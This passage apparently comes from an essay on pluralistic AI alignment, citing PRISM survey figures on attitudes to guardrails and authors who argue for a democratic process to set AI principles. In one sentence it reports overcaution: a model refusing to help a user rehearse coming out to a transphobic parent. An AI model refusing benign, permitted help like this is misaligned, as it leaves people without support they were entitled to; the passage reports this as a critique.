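People who favor an inclusive approach worry that whoever sets the restrictions will mistake their own values for neutral ones. Among the 11% of PRISM participants who mentioned guardrails, 65% wanted them, 23% opposed them, and the rest had mixed feelings. One opponent described a model's refusal to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. A rule meant to protect a minority had failed someone it could have helped, and a developer who dismissed opponents of guardrails as unreasonable would not have heard about it.

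Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that alignment is a political problem. They want a fair, democratic process to choose its principles, with regulatory oversight and more diverse people in charge. Supporters of restrictions can also accept such a process to decide what the restrictions should be. But holding a vote requires deciding who can vote, and people who never use a chatbot may still be affected by what it tells their neighbors.
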